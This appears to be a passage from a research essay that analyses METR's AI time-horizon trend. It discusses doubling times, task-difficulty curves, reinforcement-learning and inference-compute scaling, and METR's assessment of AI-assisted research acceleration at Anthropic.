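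Even one doubling greatly changes the forecast delay. Growing from 16 hours to a month (167 hours) takes about 3.4 doublings. If the horizon had returned to doubling every seven months in May 2026, it would reach a month in spring 2028, around the time OpenAI's compute growth is due to slow. If it doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach a month in spring 2027. In both cases, most of the four-year delay for month-long tasks at 50% reliability disappears, even if horizon growth remains exactly proportional to compute growth.

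The delay is more likely to remain at 80% reliability. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, as is typical, it was about three hours in May 2026. If it doubles every seven months, it would take more than three years to reach one month, by which time the projected slowdown would be well under way. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, it would reach one month in early 2028.

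## Whether equal multiples of horizon mean equal progress

Assuming a constant gain in horizon per tenfold increase in effective compute means treating growth from 3 minutes to 30 minutes as the same amount of progress as growth from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because both multiply the horizon by ten. If some tenfold increases in horizon are much easier for AI than others, the gain will vary as horizons grow, even if the models improve at a steady rate.

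METR assumes a logistic curve in which every doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by the same amount, so equal multiples of horizon require equal gains in log-odds. With the typical drop of 0.6 per doubling, an agent's log-odds must rise by about 2 on every task for its horizon to go from 3 minutes to 30, which multiplies its odds of success by about seven. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours requires the same rise again.

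### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks, using results from 26 AI systems. They replaced the logarithm of task length with a flexible function f:

log-odds of success = a − b · f(log₂ t)

Here f is a spline, a smooth curve made of short pieces joined end to end. It can bend anywhere but can never fall as tasks get longer. All 26 systems share the same f and b, and each has its own a, so f converts the time a task takes people into its difficulty for AI. A second version of the model also lets each task be harder or easier than its length suggests, and lets related tasks share these differences.

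A flexible curve always fits the data used to fit it at least as well as a straight line does, so Nguyen and Fithian compared the two on tasks not used for fitting. They divided the 79 families of related tasks into five groups and predicted each group's results from the other four. Both versions of the curve beat the straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy. The improvement came largely from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for most individual systems it was too small to distinguish from noise.

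The fitted f is close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. With a drop of 0.6 per doubling, a system that completes 70% of two-minute tasks should complete about 18% of half-hour tasks. If f is flat over that range, it completes nearly 70% of those too. When a system completes about 50% of the tasks in this range, its horizon is poorly defined, since a slight improvement can move the horizon from a few minutes to half an hour. Moving it from 30 minutes to 5 hours requires a much larger improvement.

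### Whether the flat stretch caused the acceleration

The flat stretch may have added some speed in 2024. Between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the horizon rose from about 5 minutes to 60, doubling about every 80 days, and most of that rise was across the flat stretch. But the flat stretch can't explain the fast growth afterwards. If easy tasks had produced all the extra speed, growth should have returned to its old rate once horizons passed 30 minutes. Growth from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6 was still faster than the long-run rate, even using the lowest estimate for Opus 4.6.

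Nguyen and Fithian's ability scores provide stronger evidence. A system's ability is the number a in the formula, and increasing it raises the system's log-odds of success equally on tasks of every length. Ability doesn't depend on converting difficulty back into minutes, so crossing the flat stretch doesn't artificially inflate it. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled the abilities to match the logarithms of METR's published horizons, they almost coincided (R² = 0.996). The horizons from their own spline model were visibly further from METR's.

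They explain this by the small size of the flat stretch. METR's method fits a straight line to results on tasks of all lengths, so one flat stretch has little effect on the line. METR's horizons therefore behave like ability scores expressed in minutes, and their acceleration is mostly an acceleration in ability.

With an R² of 0.996, the relationship could still curve slightly. If constant curvature accounted for all the remaining variation, and the systems were evenly spread across the ability range, a unit of ability would add about 1.3 times as many horizon doublings in the upper half of the range as in the lower half. This would explain only part of the recent acceleration, since horizons have been growing 1.8 to 2.2 times as fast as the long-run trend.

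The flat stretch matters more if the minutes are taken literally. Nguyen and Fithian's estimates for some systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes fall outside METR's 95% intervals, and calculations of recent growth often start from GPT-4o, which is in this range. The doubling time from GPT-4o to Opus 4.6 would be about 113 days instead of 88 if GPT-4o's horizon were 15 minutes instead of 5, and about 75 days if it were 2 minutes.

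### Failure rates and task length

The relationship between length and difficulty may also change for tasks longer than those in METR's suite. One simple model predicts equal steps at every length. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human time. A long task has more steps that could end the attempt, so success becomes exponentially less likely with length:

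chance of success = e^(−h·t)

where h is the failure rate per minute and t is the task's length. Setting the chance to one half gives a 50% horizon of ln 2 ÷ h, or about 0.69/h. With a failure rate of 1% per minute, the horizon is 69 minutes. Halving the rate to 0.5% doubles the horizon to 139 minutes, and halving it again doubles the horizon again. If every tenfold increase in effective compute cut the failure rate to a third, it would triple the horizon, whether the horizon started at a minute or a month.

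The model also predicts an 80% horizon about a third as long as the 50% horizon, whereas Kwa and colleagues measured 80% horizons four to six times shorter. Success falls more gradually with length than a constant failure rate implies. Later analyses therefore let the rate change during a task, using a Weibull curve:

chance of success = e^(−(t/s)^κ)

Here s sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant if κ is 1 and falls during the task if κ is below 1. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis that put κ at 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for humans. Ord dropped the constant-rate hypothesis in 2026 and concluded that agents' failure rates fall during a task.

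When κ is 0.7, halving the failure rate throughout a task multiplies the horizon by 2.7 instead of 2. When κ is at the human value, it multiplies the horizon by 6.5. If AI agents' κ moved towards the human value as they improved, each further halving would multiply the horizon by more than the last.

Zhao shows that METR's curves can't establish that κ describes what happens within a task. Suppose half the tasks of every length have a constant failure rate of 10% per minute and the other half have 0.1%. Average success drops from 100% on the shortest tasks to 68% on ten-minute tasks, but only from 47% to 44% between one hour and two. The failure rate appears to fall with length, although it is constant within every task, because nearly all the successes on longer tasks come from the easier half.

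Repeated attempts at the same task can help separate these explanations. If failure rates are constant within tasks, passing a one-hour task twice is as likely as passing a two-hour task once. If failure rates fall during a task, passing the one-hour task twice is less likely than passing the two-hour task once. Zhao found no model with clear evidence of falling rates. For five leading models, results on METR's first suite suggested rising rates. On the enlarged suite, the results depended on how METR had obtained the human times. These tests rest on assumptions that can't be verified with METR's data, including that task difficulty varies in the same way at every length.

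Zhao also converts published results on four repeated attempts into values for the model. With those values, halving every task's failure rate multiplies the horizon by only about 1.5. So data from the same task suites can imply a multiplier of 2.7 or 1.5, depending on whether failure rates vary within tasks or between them. In both cases the multiplier is the same at every length, so equal proportional cuts in failure rates still produce equal multiples of the horizon.

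The apparent rise in failure rates may only mean that human time is a rough measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of sets of repeated attempts were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if attempts were independent. This suggests that an agent usually can do a particular task or can't. Longer horizons may therefore come from learning to do more kinds of task, more than from making fewer random slips per minute.

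### The case for easier doublings

The AI Futures Project expects each doubling of the horizon to require less effective compute than the one before. Eli Lifland, one of its forecasters, explained why in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He expects an AI system to eventually beat the best humans at almost every task, however long. Its success rate would then stay above 50% at every task length, making its 50% horizon infinite. If a finite amount of effective compute can build such a system, infinitely many doublings must fit into a finite number of orders of magnitude, which is possible only if the doublings eventually require less and less compute.

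METR's formula gives the horizon as 2^(a/b) minutes, so the horizon grows without limit as the steepness b approaches zero. For an agent with a horizon of 128 minutes and a b of 0.6, halving b while holding a fixed raises the horizon to about 273 hours. Lifland predicts that the curves will flatten in this way as agents get better at long tasks, but said this did not seem to be happening yet.

He also argues that moving from long tasks to even longer ones requires fewer new skills. An agent has to learn many different things to go from one-minute to five-minute tasks, but one that can already do a 100-year task knows how to plan, notice errors and change its approach, and would need little more for a 500-year task. Better error correction also helps at many points within a long task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* applies this to software engineering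 tasks whose results are easy to check. An agent that keeps finding and fixing its own mistakes can continue indefinitely, and Redwood thinks horizons on these tasks are already growing faster than exponentially.

The AI Futures Model uses a number called the doubling difficulty growth factor to represent how the difficulty of doubling the horizon changes. This is the effective compute needed for one doubling, in orders of magnitude, divided by the amount needed for the previous doubling. If the first doubling takes d orders of magnitude and the factor is r, the next ones take d·r, d·r² and so on. If r is below 1, all the doublings together take d/(1 − r) orders of magnitude, at which point the horizon becomes infinite.

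The table starts from a horizon doubling that takes 0.6 orders of magnitude of effective compute, close to the long-run average at central input rates. The third column shows how much the horizon would grow per tenfold increase in effective compute at the rate of the next doubling after it has grown about a thousandfold, for example from 3 minutes to 51 hours.

| Difficulty factor | Initial gain per tenfold | Gain after ten doublings | Orders of magnitude until the horizon is infinite |
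|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 3.2 | No limit |
| 0.99 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 60 |
| 0.95 | 3.2 | 6.9 | 12 |
| 0.9 | 3.2 | 27 | 6 |

If effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year, six orders of magnitude take a little over five years and 60 take more than 50 years. Yet Lifland's argument is consistent with all the factors below 1. It is a reason to expect the gain to rise eventually, but it is little help in predicting whether the gain will rise noticeably over the next few tenfold increases.

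Forecasters therefore choose the factor largely by judgement. Lifland said the project's original model used 0.9 because it seemed roughly reasonable, and gave faster-than-exponential and exponential growth 45% weight each. He now gives faster-than-exponential growth 90%, with a wide range of possible factors. To set them, he estimated how hard various jumps in horizon would be relative to one another, without looking at what factor those estimates implied, and also gave some weight to past data.

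The choice strongly affects forecasts. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing this factor alone can move the arrival of an AI able to replace a developer's whole coding staff from 2028 to 2049. METR's researcher Thomas Kwa considers time horizons too poorly defined to determine the factor, and his simpler model doesn't use them. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo found that assuming exponential growth delayed this milestone by five years, to 2034, but that exponential growth with a doubling time of about four months reached it in 2030. So the current growth rate matters about as much as whether growth is exponential.

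### Evidence against easier doublings

A factor of 0.9 roughly matches the recent acceleration. Horizons doubled 7.7 times between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6, and a factor of 0.9 would raise the elasticity about 2.2-fold over that many doublings. However, the same factor would also have produced a similar speed-up as horizons grew from seconds to minutes, and METR's data up to March 2025 showed no sign of one.

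Kokotajlo expects faster-than-exponential growth on theoretical grounds, but he leans against treating the acceleration as evidence that doublings get easier. Progress on other benchmarks sped up at about the same time, and the argument about infinite horizons doesn't apply to them. He thinks a temporary boost from reinforcement learning is a more likely cause. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), forecasters took account of the newer horizons and shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months.

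The claim that horizons must become infinite also depends on how evaluators define task length. METR times only successful human attempts. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP and worked at METR at the time of the interview, described tasks that one person in 10,000 can do in an hour. An AI that succeeds on 30% of them does far better than people, yet its 50% horizon on those tasks is below an hour. A system could therefore outperform humans at every length and still have a finite horizon. Lifland prefers a definition that picks a suitable person and assumes they would finish eventually. He also counts an AI as successful only if it works at least as efficiently as that person.

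There are also reasons to expect doublings to get harder. The gain fell slightly with scale in the Llama and Qwen families, where the training method stayed the same. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason for difficulty to keep rising evenly beyond about 30 hours, the length of the longest tasks now in METR's suite. Difficulty could rise more steeply on longer tasks. Kokotajlo notes that METR spends far more to build longer tasks and to time people on them. Developers who train agents on long tasks presumably face similar costs and get less feedback per hour of work.

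This evidence includes few tasks longer than a day. A roughly constant gain is a reasonable assumption for the range METR has measured, but the gain could be much larger or much smaller for tasks that take months.

### Other kinds of work

The relationship between task length and difficulty also varies by type of work. METR's 2025 comparison of domains found that horizons doubled about every 3 months on a mathematics contest, but only every 20 months for Tesla's self-driving system. If effective compute grew 13.5-fold a year in both domains, each tenfold increase would multiply the horizon by about 12 in mathematics and 1.4 in driving. The driving figure is only illustrative, because growth in the compute used for language models is weak evidence of how Tesla's inputs grew.

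Horizons for operating a computer by sight were about two years behind those for mathematics and programming but grew at similar rates. A domain with short horizons could therefore have about the same gain per tenfold increase in effective compute as one with longer horizons, even if it reaches any given horizon years later.

In some domains a horizon means little because longer tasks are barely harder. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67% of those about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend gives a 50% horizon of more than 1,000 minutes. But a question about a long video may need no more steps than one about a short video, so the model can't be assumed to do 1,000 minutes of work. METR left out benchmarks on which most models' odds of failure rose less than 1.28-fold with each doubling of task length.

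Task length can also stop predicting difficulty as models improve. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the best models did only slightly worse on long questions than on short ones, so METR couldn't measure their horizons reliably. Lifland expects success rates to fall less with task length as agents approach an infinite horizon, but the same pattern can mean that a benchmark has become too easy or that its remaining failures come from faulty questions.

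METR's comparison probably over-represents domains with fast progress. Benchmark tasks are usually cheap to run and score, which also makes them easy to train on, and researchers may tend to build benchmarks where they expect progress soon. Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues in which how long tasks take humans poorly predicted AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. An estimate of how much the horizon grows with compute would mean little for such work, so forecasters may need to track success rates directly.

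## Reinforcement learning and inference compute as uncounted inputs

Uneven task difficulty explains little of the faster horizon growth since 2024, so changes in the inputs may explain it. Since late 2024, developers have greatly expanded reinforcement learning (RL), which trains models on scored attempts at tasks. The resulting models also use more compute while working on a task, called inference compute. Estimates of training compute barely reflect the growth of RL, and they exclude inference compute. If either RL or inference compute lengthened horizons, the gain per tenfold increase in effective compute would appear to rise, even if it would be constant with all inputs counted.

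### Growth from a tiny share of training

Suppose a developer spends 1,000 units of compute on a model's initial training and one unit on RL, so RL is about 0.1% of the run. For the next model, the developer keeps initial training the same and raises RL to 1,000 units. RL is now half the run and has grown a thousandfold, but total training compute has only about doubled, from 1,001 units to 2,000. If the developer had instead kept the total at 1,001 units and split it evenly between initial training and RL, RL would still have grown about 500-fold.

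Doubling training compute adds 0.3 orders of magnitude. At the long-run gain of 3.1-fold per tenfold increase in compute, that should lengthen the time horizon about 1.4-fold. If the extra RL lengthens it by more than that, the gain per tenfold increase will appear higher.

Outsiders have little data on how much RL helps. Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025) estimates it from charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model, showing scores on AIME, a mathematics contest. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. At these rates, RL compute must grow by twice as many orders of magnitude for the same improvement, so 10,000 times the RL compute helps about as much as 100 times the inference compute. A chart for o3, the next model, shows a similar slope.

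Ord combined this with earlier estimates that 1,000 times the inference compute has about the same effect as 100 times the training compute. On that basis, RL compute must grow about a millionfold to match a hundredfold increase in initial training compute, which was roughly the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. RL started so small that, by Ord's estimate, developers had already scaled it up about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training.

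These estimates fit the unexplained growth in horizons surprisingly well. Estimates of training compute would include at most 0.3 of the two orders of magnitude in a hundredfold increase. If horizons grow 3.1-fold for each tenfold increase in effective compute, the other 1.7 would lengthen them about sevenfold. The unexplained growth over two years is nearly eightfold if horizons double every 3.6 months. Some of this agreement must be luck, since the RL rate comes from one company's models on one mathematics contest. If developers had scaled RL up 10,000-fold instead of a millionfold, RL would explain about 4.5-fold growth.

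### The predicted return to the older trend

Scaling up RL adds little to total training compute only while RL is a small share of it. Once RL takes up half the compute, another tenfold increase in RL raises the total 5.5-fold. By Ord's rates, this would lengthen the horizon about 1.5-fold, whereas a 5.5-fold increase in effective compute would normally lengthen it 2.3-fold. A developer who kept adding RL would therefore see the horizon grow less for each tenfold increase in training compute than it did before 2024.

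xAI may have reached this point first. A chart from its launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that RL had used about as much compute as initial training. Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not far behind, and that one more tenfold increase in RL would end the period of cheap growth.

In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* used this argument to forecast that growth would slow once RL made up a sizeable part of compute spending, with the doubling time returning to seven months in 2026 or 2027. Models would keep the horizon length they had already gained, so RL would have put them about two years ahead of the old trend without changing its slope.

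So far, the horizon data show no slowdown. The 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November is almost the same as the 3.5-month pace that the essay predicted would end. The Epoch Capabilities Index has also kept rising at its faster pace. Cotra forecast in January that the longest horizon at year's end would probably be between 15 and 40 hours, but by March considered the year's software forecasts much too conservative.

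This is stronger evidence against a slowdown early in 2026 than against one late in the year, because a doubling time fitted to a year or two of releases changes slowly and METR's measurements are least reliable for the newest models. The forecast also allowed for a return to the old trend in 2027, which nobody can check yet.

Experience in 2025 supports Ord's view that RL is an inefficient use of compute. ryan_greenblatt had thought there was a reasonable case for eight-hour horizons by August if developers greatly expanded RL. They did expand it, but GPT-5 reached only a little over two hours, and no model made a very large jump.

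### Token budgets and measured horizons

Reasoning models write out their working in tokens (short pieces of text), and each token takes compute to generate. More tokens let a model compare approaches and catch mistakes that would otherwise make it fail. Evaluators also limit how many tokens an agent may use on a task, and the agent fails if it runs out before finishing. A larger limit can therefore lengthen a model's measured horizon without any change to the model.

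METR tries to set token limits high enough that they don't affect its results. When it evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, it allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest limit at the time. Tokens beyond five million helped only modestly. In a February note, METR (2026) raised the limit for Claude Opus 4.5 from 8 million tokens to 32 million, using Anthropic's own agent software, and the time horizon barely changed. Higher limits are therefore unlikely to have caused much of the growth METR measured.

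METR also plots the horizon each model would have had with fewer tokens, counting every unfinished attempt as a failure. On the first task suite, GPT-4o's horizon levels off at around ten minutes, while GPT-5's keeps rising to more than two hours. On the enlarged suite, GPT-5's horizon rises from about 30 seconds to three and a half hours as the spending limit per task increases. These curves probably understate what a model could do on a small budget, because an agent stopped early may have been about to submit an answer, and might have done so in time if asked to work within the limit.

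Newer models benefit from larger token budgets on other tests too. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave models 10 to 1,000 times the usual number of tokens. Scores rose substantially on several benchmarks, including ones for advanced mathematics and cybersecurity. With large budgets, newer models solved harder tasks and were more reliable. A tight token limit would therefore hide some of the difference between old and new models, so the measured gain per tenfold increase in effective compute depends partly on the limit the evaluator chooses.

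### Horizons without visible reasoning

Stopping models from reasoning in text removes most of the benefit of extra inference compute. Ward, Gould and Woodruff did this with 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. "No-CoT" means without a chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem. The models answered questions from 43 benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics, programming and general knowledge, and had to start answering immediately.

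Without visible reasoning, the 50% horizon doubled every 373 days, with a 95% interval of 167 to 691 days. It reached only about three minutes with GPT-5.5, a 2026 model. If effective compute grew 13.5-fold a year, this horizon grew about 1.8-fold for each tenfold increase in effective compute. Uncertainty in the doubling time alone gives a range of 1.4 to 3.8. Ward and colleagues compare this with METR's doubling time of about half a year for agents that can reason in text. They found that the two trends diverged after GPT-4, and they attribute most of the progress since then to reasoning in text.

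The comparison is good evidence that recent models depend on visible reasoning, but it can't measure how much of their progress came from using more tokens. RL also teaches models to reason better with the same number of tokens, and banning visible reasoning removes this benefit too. If a developer made each reasoning step more accurate without increasing inference compute, the model's time horizon with visible reasoning would rise, but its horizon without visible reasoning might not change.

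The tasks also differ, since METR tests agents mainly on software work while Ward and colleagues used mostly short questions. For some of those questions, Claude Opus 4.7 estimated how long humans would take. The interval for the doubling time also includes METR's long-run figure of 196 days, so the difference between the trends could be much smaller than it looks.

Ward and colleagues also measured difficulty by the fewest tokens that o3-mini, a small reasoning model, needed to solve each question. By that measure, the horizon doubled every 437 days, with an interval of 341 to 571 days. This is clearer evidence of slow growth, but the interval leaves out the uncertainty in the token counts, and a horizon measured in tokens may grow at a different rate from one measured in human time.

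### The dispute over inference spending

Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* makes the most detailed case that inference compute drove recent progress. It compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Ord took to be its base model. When both used the same number of tokens, the reasoning model scored 6 percentage points higher on difficult mathematics problems. Reasoning for up to 30 times as long added another 28 points, or 82% of the total improvement. Longer reasoning accounted for 63% of the improvement on GPQA Diamond and 92% on a mock version of AIME.

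This comparison uses exam questions and covers only one pair of models, from when Anthropic introduced reasoning. It is weak evidence about why later reasoning models could do longer tasks than earlier ones, a comparison Ord called more important.

Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* applied the argument to agents, using METR's cost curves. Ord divided the spending needed to reach a given horizon by the length of that horizon, which gives an hourly cost that can be compared with a wage. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour at a horizon of 45 minutes. At two hours it cost $120 an hour, the same as a human engineer. The older o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. Ord concluded that METR's trend partly reflects unsustainable growth in spending, but warned that the OpenAI costs were estimates based on o1's prices and might be several times too high.

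Ryan Greenblatt replied in Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* that longer tasks naturally take AI more tokens, just as they take people more hours. If an agent's horizon rises from one hour to eight and its cost per task also rises eightfold, its cost relative to a person's stays the same. Only a rise in relative cost would bring AI closer to being too expensive to use. Greenblatt suspected that most progress in 2025 didn't raise relative cost, but he illustrated the argument with invented data.

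METR's published records of its test runs support Greenblatt's view. Successful attempts at tasks near a model's horizon typically cost about 3% as much as paying a person to do the same task, and this share has not risen as horizons have grown from minutes to hours. Even with every success that cost more than 1/32 of the human price excluded, the horizon has doubled about every three months since 2024. Models may succeed mostly on the cheaper tasks of a given length, which would make the 3% figure too low, but this bias would have to grow over time to hide a rise in the share.

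The records also suggest why Ord's hourly costs are so high. GPT-5's successes on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29. But its horizon reaches its full length only when the spending limit is high enough for some successes on tasks of four hours or more, because these raise the whole fitted curve. Ord's hourly cost is high because his method takes the spending limit needed for these long tasks and divides it by a horizon of only about two hours.

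Eli Lifland argues against Ord that older models can't reach long horizons at any practical budget. On METR's chart, GPT-5 was slightly more expensive than GPT-4o for ten-minute tasks. But GPT-4o's curve levelled off well below two hours, so no realistic number of extra tokens would have let it match GPT-5 on two-hour tasks. An exchange rate between training and inference compute applies only where the older model's curve is still rising. In a July note on measuring ability, METR (2026) likewise gave reasons to believe that new models reach scores that were almost impossible for earlier ones at any cost.

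Lifland's argument shows that more inference compute was not enough on its own to produce the longer horizons, though it may have been necessary. GPT-5 has a horizon of seconds on a tiny inference budget, and GPT-4o has a horizon of minutes on a very large one. Because better training and longer reasoning depend on each other, there is no single correct way to divide the growth between them. Still, higher inference spending is unlikely to have caused most of the acceleration, because the cost of inference relative to human work has been stable.

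### Whether a fuller count restores a constant gain

Counting RL could bring the gain in time horizons back to about 3 per tenfold increase in effective compute for 2024 and 2025. A constant gain would require effective compute to grow faster than its usual 13.5-fold a year. The table compares the extra compute needed with what RL and longer reasoning might have supplied, using Ord's exchange rates and leaving out the RL already included in estimates of training compute.

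| | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| Needed over two years, horizon doubling every 3.6 months | 1.8 |
| Needed over two years, horizon doubling every 89 days | 2.7 |
| Supplied if RL grew 10,000-fold | 1.3 |
| Supplied if RL grew a millionfold | 1.7 |
| Supplied by reasoning 30 times as long | 1.0 |

The exchange rate between inference and training compute has some independent support. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) found that saving one order of magnitude of training compute takes about 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference compute, close to Ord's 1.5. But the paper's example, which uses 1.6 million tokens in place of 111,300 for the same GPQA Diamond score, implies a rate of about 1.2. At that rate, a millionfold increase in RL would supply the equivalent of 2.2 orders of magnitude of training compute instead of 1.7.

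The contributions of RL and longer reasoning overlap, so adding them would overstate the total. RL teaches models to use longer reasoning, and the scores in OpenAI's RL chart probably include some of that benefit. The figure for longer reasoning comes from exam questions, and METR's cost records suggest that longer reasoning contributed less on long tasks. RL's contribution should be added only to efficiency estimates that exclude post-training, such as the threefold rate from text prediction, and not to Ho's tenfold estimate, which already includes it.

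RL explains growth in 2026 much less well. Another year of doubling every 3.6 months requires about 0.9 orders of magnitude beyond the usual growth in effective compute. At Ord's rates, RL compute would have to grow almost 500-fold to supply that. If RL already used about as much compute as initial training, total training compute would have to grow about 250-fold, far more than any developer could afford. Either RL became much more efficient, or developers began the year with far less RL compute than Ord believed, or something else lengthened horizons.

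Outsiders can't tell which, because developers rarely publish how much compute they spend on RL. The most useful evidence would be METR horizons for versions of one model that differ only in how much RL they received, each tested at several token budgets. Public releases can't provide this, because successive models also differ in their data, size and initial training. METR's token counts are also hard to compare between models, because the software running the agents differs. Outside evaluators who get access can publish only part of what they learn. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

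## Faster research as an explanation of the acceleration

Cheap growth in reinforcement learning (RL) could explain most of the faster horizon growth in 2024 and 2025, but it is unlikely to explain the faster growth in 2026. Developers may also now be finding better training methods more quickly. Algorithmic efficiency would then grow more than threefold a year, and effective compute would grow faster too. Horizons could keep doubling every few months even if each tenfold increase in effective compute still multiplied them by only about three.

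For faster research to explain the acceleration, efficiency would have to grow 23-fold a year if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months and each tenfold increase in effective compute multiplies it by a constant factor. In orders of magnitude, that is nearly three times as fast as threefold annual growth. Developers could have achieved this by having AI systems do part of the research, by running more experiments, or both.

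### Two accelerations

AI assistance came too late to explain the acceleration in 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that from 2023 to 2025 people used chatbots to generate short snippets of code and copied them into text editors. Anthropic reports that code output per engineer stayed roughly constant from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code itself. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) reports that code per person was 2.5 times the earlier level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and eight times in the second.

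Outside Anthropic, AI tools may have slowed some programmers down as late as the spring of 2025. In a METR trial from February to June of that year, experienced open-source developers worked about 20% more slowly with AI tools (METR, 2026). METR started a larger trial in August 2025 but considers the results unreliable because many developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI. Their refusal suggests the tools had become much more useful, though it doesn't show by how much.

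The 2024 acceleration coincided with the first reasoning models. Davidson treats the speed-up from RL as a case where progress became easier, so the same research effort brought more improvement. This would also count as faster growth in efficiency, but human researchers made the discovery.

METR's assessment of Anthropic compares progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025. The earlier period already includes most of the first acceleration, so any speed-up METR found is a later, additional one.

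### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though they said 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not surprise them.

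The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). METR estimated that AECI has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny lists two explanations that METR considered. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later growth look too fast. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would distort a pooled comparison. Between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5.2, the public index rose about 19 points a year, compared with a trend of about 14. That ratio is also roughly 1.4, but it depends on only two models.

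Mowshowitz notes that adding unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7, the figure Anthropic had published with an earlier model, to 1.9. The data from public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with the same growth rate before and after. A single jump would be little evidence about future growth, whereas a higher growth rate would keep widening the lead over the old trend.

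AECI also gets less precise as models improve. Most of its benchmarks were already too easy for Mythos Preview, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on that model's system card (Anthropic's report on its abilities and risks). The few harder benchmarks therefore strongly influence the newest scores. Anthropic's internal data share few models and tests with the public data, which makes it hard to place both on one scale.

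Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence, including details of bottlenecks and estimates of algorithmic progress, which would bear directly on whether efficiency now grows faster. But publishing everything might not have settled that question, since METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

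### From the index to time horizons

METR's assessment measures growth in a benchmark index, ECI, not in time horizons. The factor of 1.9 would also apply to horizons if each doubling of the horizon corresponded to the same rise in the index. Past data roughly fit this. Before the trend changed in 2024, ECI rose about 8 points a year and horizons doubled about every 210 days, which is 4.6 points per doubling. At the later pace of 15 points a year, a doubling time of 3.6 months gives about 4.5 points per doubling, and a doubling time of 89 days gives 3.7.

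If this relationship still holds, the horizons of Anthropic's models should now double every 47 to 58 days, 1.9 times as fast as the recent range of 89 to 110 days. For all developers' models, the factor of 1.4 would imply a doubling time of 64 to 79 days. METR has not reported doubling times this short, but a trend fitted over several years is slow to show a recent change.

The horizons of Anthropic's own models can't settle it either. The interval for Mythos Preview's horizon in April 2026 is 8.5 to 55 hours. If Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was exactly five hours in November 2025, the doubling time could be anywhere from about 40 to 180 days, which includes both the older pace and the one that AECI would imply.

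A proper conversion would require METR to measure horizons for the models behind the AECI trend, including the unreleased ones. METR could then estimate the number of AECI points per horizon doubling for Anthropic's models, instead of using the figure from the public index. METR would also need enough tasks longer than a day to check whether that number stays the same. If each doubling now takes more points than before, AECI could rise twice as fast while horizons grow at their old rate.

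So the horizon data don't yet show a second acceleration for AI assistance to explain, but horizons have kept growing quickly after RL should have become expensive to scale. AI-assisted research could have replaced the boost from RL. In that case, it would have raised efficiency growth above its old rate without making horizons grow faster than in 2024 and 2025.

### The cause of the speed-up at Anthropic

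METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI assistance accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but says this is substantially uncertain. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, as Lorica (2026) also reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, so METR's 80% mostly describes people working faster with AI.

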